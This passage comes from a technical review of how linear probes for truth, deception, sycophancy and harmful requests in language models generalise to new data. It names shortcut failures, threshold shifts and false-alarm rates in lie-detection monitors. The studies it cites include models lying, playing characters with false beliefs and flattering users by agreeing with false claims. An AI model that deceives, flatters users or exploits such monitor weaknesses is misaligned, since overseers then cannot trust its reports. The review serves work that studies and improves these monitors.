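h = a·t·g + b·t·s·q,

where g and q are directions at right angles, each of length one. The direction g carries truth itself, and q carries a signal that flips with negation, such as the association between a city and a country. In affirmative statements s is always 1, so both signals track truth and a difference-of-means probe picks up both, with weights proportional to a·g + b·q. Its output is then proportional to

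t(a² + s·b²).

For negated statements this is t(a² − b²), which has the wrong sign whenever b is larger than a. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the q direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the g direction about 10%, so the model predicts a reversal there. The shares were equal at layer 12, and g explained more in later layers. Training on statements together with their negations cancels the q signal, because q then has the same average for true and false statements.

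### Recovered accuracy across 18 datasets

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2024 tested transfer on a larger scale. It combined eight ways of fitting a probe, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, which gave about 1,500 probes, and tested each on every dataset. It measured recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the best accuracy any probe reached on that dataset. From layer 13 on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best one recovered 92.8% on average.

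Recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better than they are because it doesn't subtract chance. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time. If the best probe on a hard dataset is 62% accurate, guessing recovers 81% of that accuracy and counts as a success. If the best probe is 95% accurate, recovering 80% means an accuracy of 76%, which is only 58% of the way from guessing to the best score. The measure that Mallen and colleagues used for their quirky models avoids this problem by subtracting a low reference score. The recovered-accuracy experiment also mostly compared the scores of two answers to the same question, which requires no threshold. A monitor usually needs a threshold because it has only one answer to score.

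The measure can also be too strict. Part of the best probe's accuracy on a dataset may come from shortcuts that work only on that dataset. A probe that detected only truth would then recover less than 100%.

The best probe was trained on dbpedia_14, where the task is to pick the topic of a short text, so shared subject matter probably doesn't explain the transfer. But a probe that detected whether an answer fits the question would transfer between these datasets as well as one that detected truth, and so might a probe that detected likely text. Negated statements are a good test of whether a probe detects likelihood, because the false ones are usually the likelier text. According to a comment on the post, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. Truth probes often worked on negated statements anyway.

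### One truth direction or several

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect a shared truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near true ones, and false statements near false ones, a model can better predict the rest of a text by tracking whether the text has been true so far. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It quickly memorised individual facts, and after much longer training it also separated true from false statements linearly.

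The broadest recent test is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two sets of lies. In one set, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

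In the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 on it and a probe for honesty near 1, so a score around 0.55 fits neither.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one dataset fails to find it. But the joint probe could succeed even if each dataset had its own truth direction, orthogonal to the others. The sum of those directions would separate true from false statements in every dataset, much as Gurnee and Tegmark's sum of country directions predicts latitude. It would fail on any dataset whose direction was not included in the sum. Training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out would distinguish these explanations better.

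Ying and colleagues consider the same possibility when they discuss their interventions. Changing a smaller model's activations along most of the dataset-specific directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while changing them along the general direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

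They can also predict almost exactly which probes will transfer. For a probe with weights w_A and a probe trained on the test dataset with weights w_B, they compute

cos_Σ = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This predicts the transferred AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. The second probe's outputs nearly match the labels there, so the formula mostly measures whether the first probe's outputs do too. It still has a useful implication. Azizian and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth directions from different tasks are nearly at right angles, but the ordinary cosine counts thousands of dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, so two such probes may agree far more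 than the angle suggests.

Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes can fail to generalize even within one topic. At layer 25, a probe trained on simple city statements also worked on negations and on statements that joined two facts with "and". It did badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Training on a version with two cities did not help. That probe scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about truth that the other probes missed. For long arithmetic expressions, even probes trained on the same task did poorly, so in that case the activations may lack the information or encode it nonlinearly.

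Other work is similarly mixed. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists sensitivity to paraphrases and typos among the known weaknesses of truth probes. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 5% to 10% when a falsehood direction was transferred between two collections of standalone claims. A direction from a third collection, whose claims depend on retrieved documents, transferred less reliably. According to Ying and colleagues, Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, and that training on more than 40 datasets largely solved the problem.

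### A mathematics test that holds out structures

False mathematical statements that sound right are easy to write. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, generated 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", where x is an object such as the integers and c is a structure such as an abelian group. In the hardest cases, x narrowly fails to be a c. For example, the symmetric group S₃ is a group but not an abelian one, so a probe that detects only whether an object and a structure belong to the same area of mathematics can't tell that "S₃ is an abelian group" is false.

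Gangloff trained linear probes on statements about all but one structure and tested each probe on the structure left out. The probes separated near misses from true statements with an AUROC of about 0.85 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 32-billion-parameter model. The scores were the same when Gangloff also held out one object. The larger model's probe was right in all 72 direct comparisons, such as the integers against S₃ for "abelian group".

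The same kind of probe on word counts scored 0.20 with the structure held out. This exaggerates the contrast, because a score this far below chance means the words do carry information about the label, but with the opposite sign for the new structure. With an object held out instead, the word-count probe scored 0.58, still far below 0.98.

This is one of the most convincing successes among the tests described here. The probe had to relate an object to a structure for which it had no training labels, and related structures in the training data could not help much with near misses. But the phrasing never changed, so the test shows transfer to new subject matter but does not show whether the probe transfers to new phrasing.

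### Deception and flattery

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, probe performance dropped more when the test data was less like the training data. The researchers trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B by putting the same true facts after a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) that called the assistant either honest or deceptive. The best AUROC was 1.000 on new facts and 0.992 on a small test set where, as in training, the replies were identical and only the system prompt differed. It was 0.706 on role-play scenarios where the replies themselves differed. The AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell from 0.996 at best on generated prompts to 0.774 on real conversations.

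The paper attributes its low scores on unfamiliar data mainly to model size, because earlier studies of models with 70 billion parameters had reported about 0.96 on both the role-play scenarios and the real conversations. But when one of those studies compared sizes directly, its probe's score rose only from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion, so size alone probably doesn't explain a gap of about 20 points.

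The study also trained probes for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. Their AUROC fell only from 0.976 to 0.879 on a new subject, arithmetic, but the paper states that it did not check whether they detect agreement in general. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, and so do 29% of the honest replies in the training data, because sometimes the user is right. By a rough calculation, a probe that detected only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above 71% of the honest ones and tie it with the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, agreement alone could account for nearly all of the 0.879.

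In a harsher test based on role-play, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Here the system prompt alone shows which answers are false, so they also placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. A third test set the correct answer against a formatting rule. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either the correct "(13)" or the wrong but properly formatted "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

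| The probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
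| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, negations and orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes seem to have learned, at least in part, whether a reply follows instructions. In most training data, honest replies also follow the prompt or the model's training, so the two properties are hard to tell apart. For their own probe, in the last row, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so a reply could not be both compliant and true. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because they built the training data with that problem in mind. Its score of 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no characters.

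von Klinski and colleagues also found a warning against relying on a fixed list of checks. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Some other shortcut must be involved that none of the three tests covers.

Not all of these are clearly failures. A probe that calls a flat-earther's claims true may be detecting what the character believes, which the network plausibly represents too. von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the normal assistant's belief as a lie, because it can mislead a user whatever role the model is playing. *Position* (2026), which criticises weak evidence in research on deceptive AI, uses a narrower definition of deception. It tested existing deception probes on openly sarcastic answers, rehearsed lines and translations of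 deceptive sentences, and the probes often raised false alarms. Flagging a flat-earther's claims is therefore correct by the first definition but may be a false alarm by the second.

A probe can also fail when the activations still encode the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the training examples came only from contexts where the model complied. In those contexts, truth and the prescribed answer could each be predicted exactly from the other, so a probe trained on any amount of this data could have learned to detect either one. A larger training set that included labelled examples without this relationship gave an AUROC of 1.000. Yoo and Skapars' method of selecting principal components, described earlier, recovers some of this kind of lost performance without retraining on the new data.

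### Requests that only sound harmful

Probes for harmful requests can easily end up detecting keywords. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Cheng Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that such probes relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word counts did as well as the probes, and both failed on new data.

The paper therefore trained its own probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", share alarming words with unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?" It held out each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart. Probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728.

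These probes also worked without retraining on later versions of the same four models. Their XSTest scores fell by at most 0.011 and rose by up to 0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. This is useful for anyone who doesn't want to train a new probe for every release, but it is little evidence of what the probes detect, because a keyword detector would also keep working when the model changed.

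Changing the prompts reduced performance more. The paper applied the same probes to OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes evidently respond in part to how harmful a request sounds, even though both classes in their training data contained alarming words.

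### Wrong direction or wrong threshold

A probe can fail on new data because its direction is wrong or, as with the office chairs earlier, only because its threshold is wrong. AUROC does not detect a wrong threshold.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for safe prompts and 2 for unsafe prompts, and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. The AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 0.72 catches 90% of the unsafe prompts and flags 24% of the safe ones. Now suppose every score is 2 points lower on a new dataset, perhaps because its prompts are longer or more polite. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.92, but the same threshold catches only 24% of the unsafe prompts.

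For the harmful-request probes, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores. The probes' directions were also less accurate on OR-Bench, so a new threshold would have fixed only part of the problem. Moving a threshold is still much easier than repairing a direction, because a sample of harmless prompts from the new source is enough to set a chosen rate of false alarms.

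Some scores mix the two kinds of failure. For example, the language-proficiency probes in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* had an average agreement score of only 0.379 on held-out collections of learners' texts. The paper reports a drop of 37.9%, although its averages give 35%. It attributes the drop to language, topic and how each collection was graded. Grades do differ between collections. Nearly all the Italian texts are at an intermediate level or below, and nearly all of one set of English essays are at that level or above. But a calculation from the published counts shows that differences between collections explain only 17% of the variance in grades, so they cannot have produced the high scores by themselves. Exam topics that differ by level within a collection could also have contributed.

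That study used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises the squared difference between the predicted and true levels, so it also penalises a constant error. If a probe ordered the Italian collection perfectly but placed every text one level too high, its kappa would be only about 0.39, close to the average for held-out collections. The kappas may therefore understate how well the probes' directions transferred. A rank correlation within each collection would have tested this.

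A good AUROC can also hide a high rate of false alarms when nothing has shifted. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a single truth direction on statements about cities and translations, with their negations, and applied it to other true and false statements in 15 fine-tuned models. The median AUROC was 0.96, but the median detection rate was only 0.50 with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, and 0.76 at 5%. With just 200 test statements, the detection rate at 1% depends on one or two of them, but normally distributed scores with the same AUROC would give similar rates. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a lie, a monitor with a detection rate of 50% and 1% false alarms would find 50 of the 100 lies in a million conversations and raise about 10,000 false alarms.
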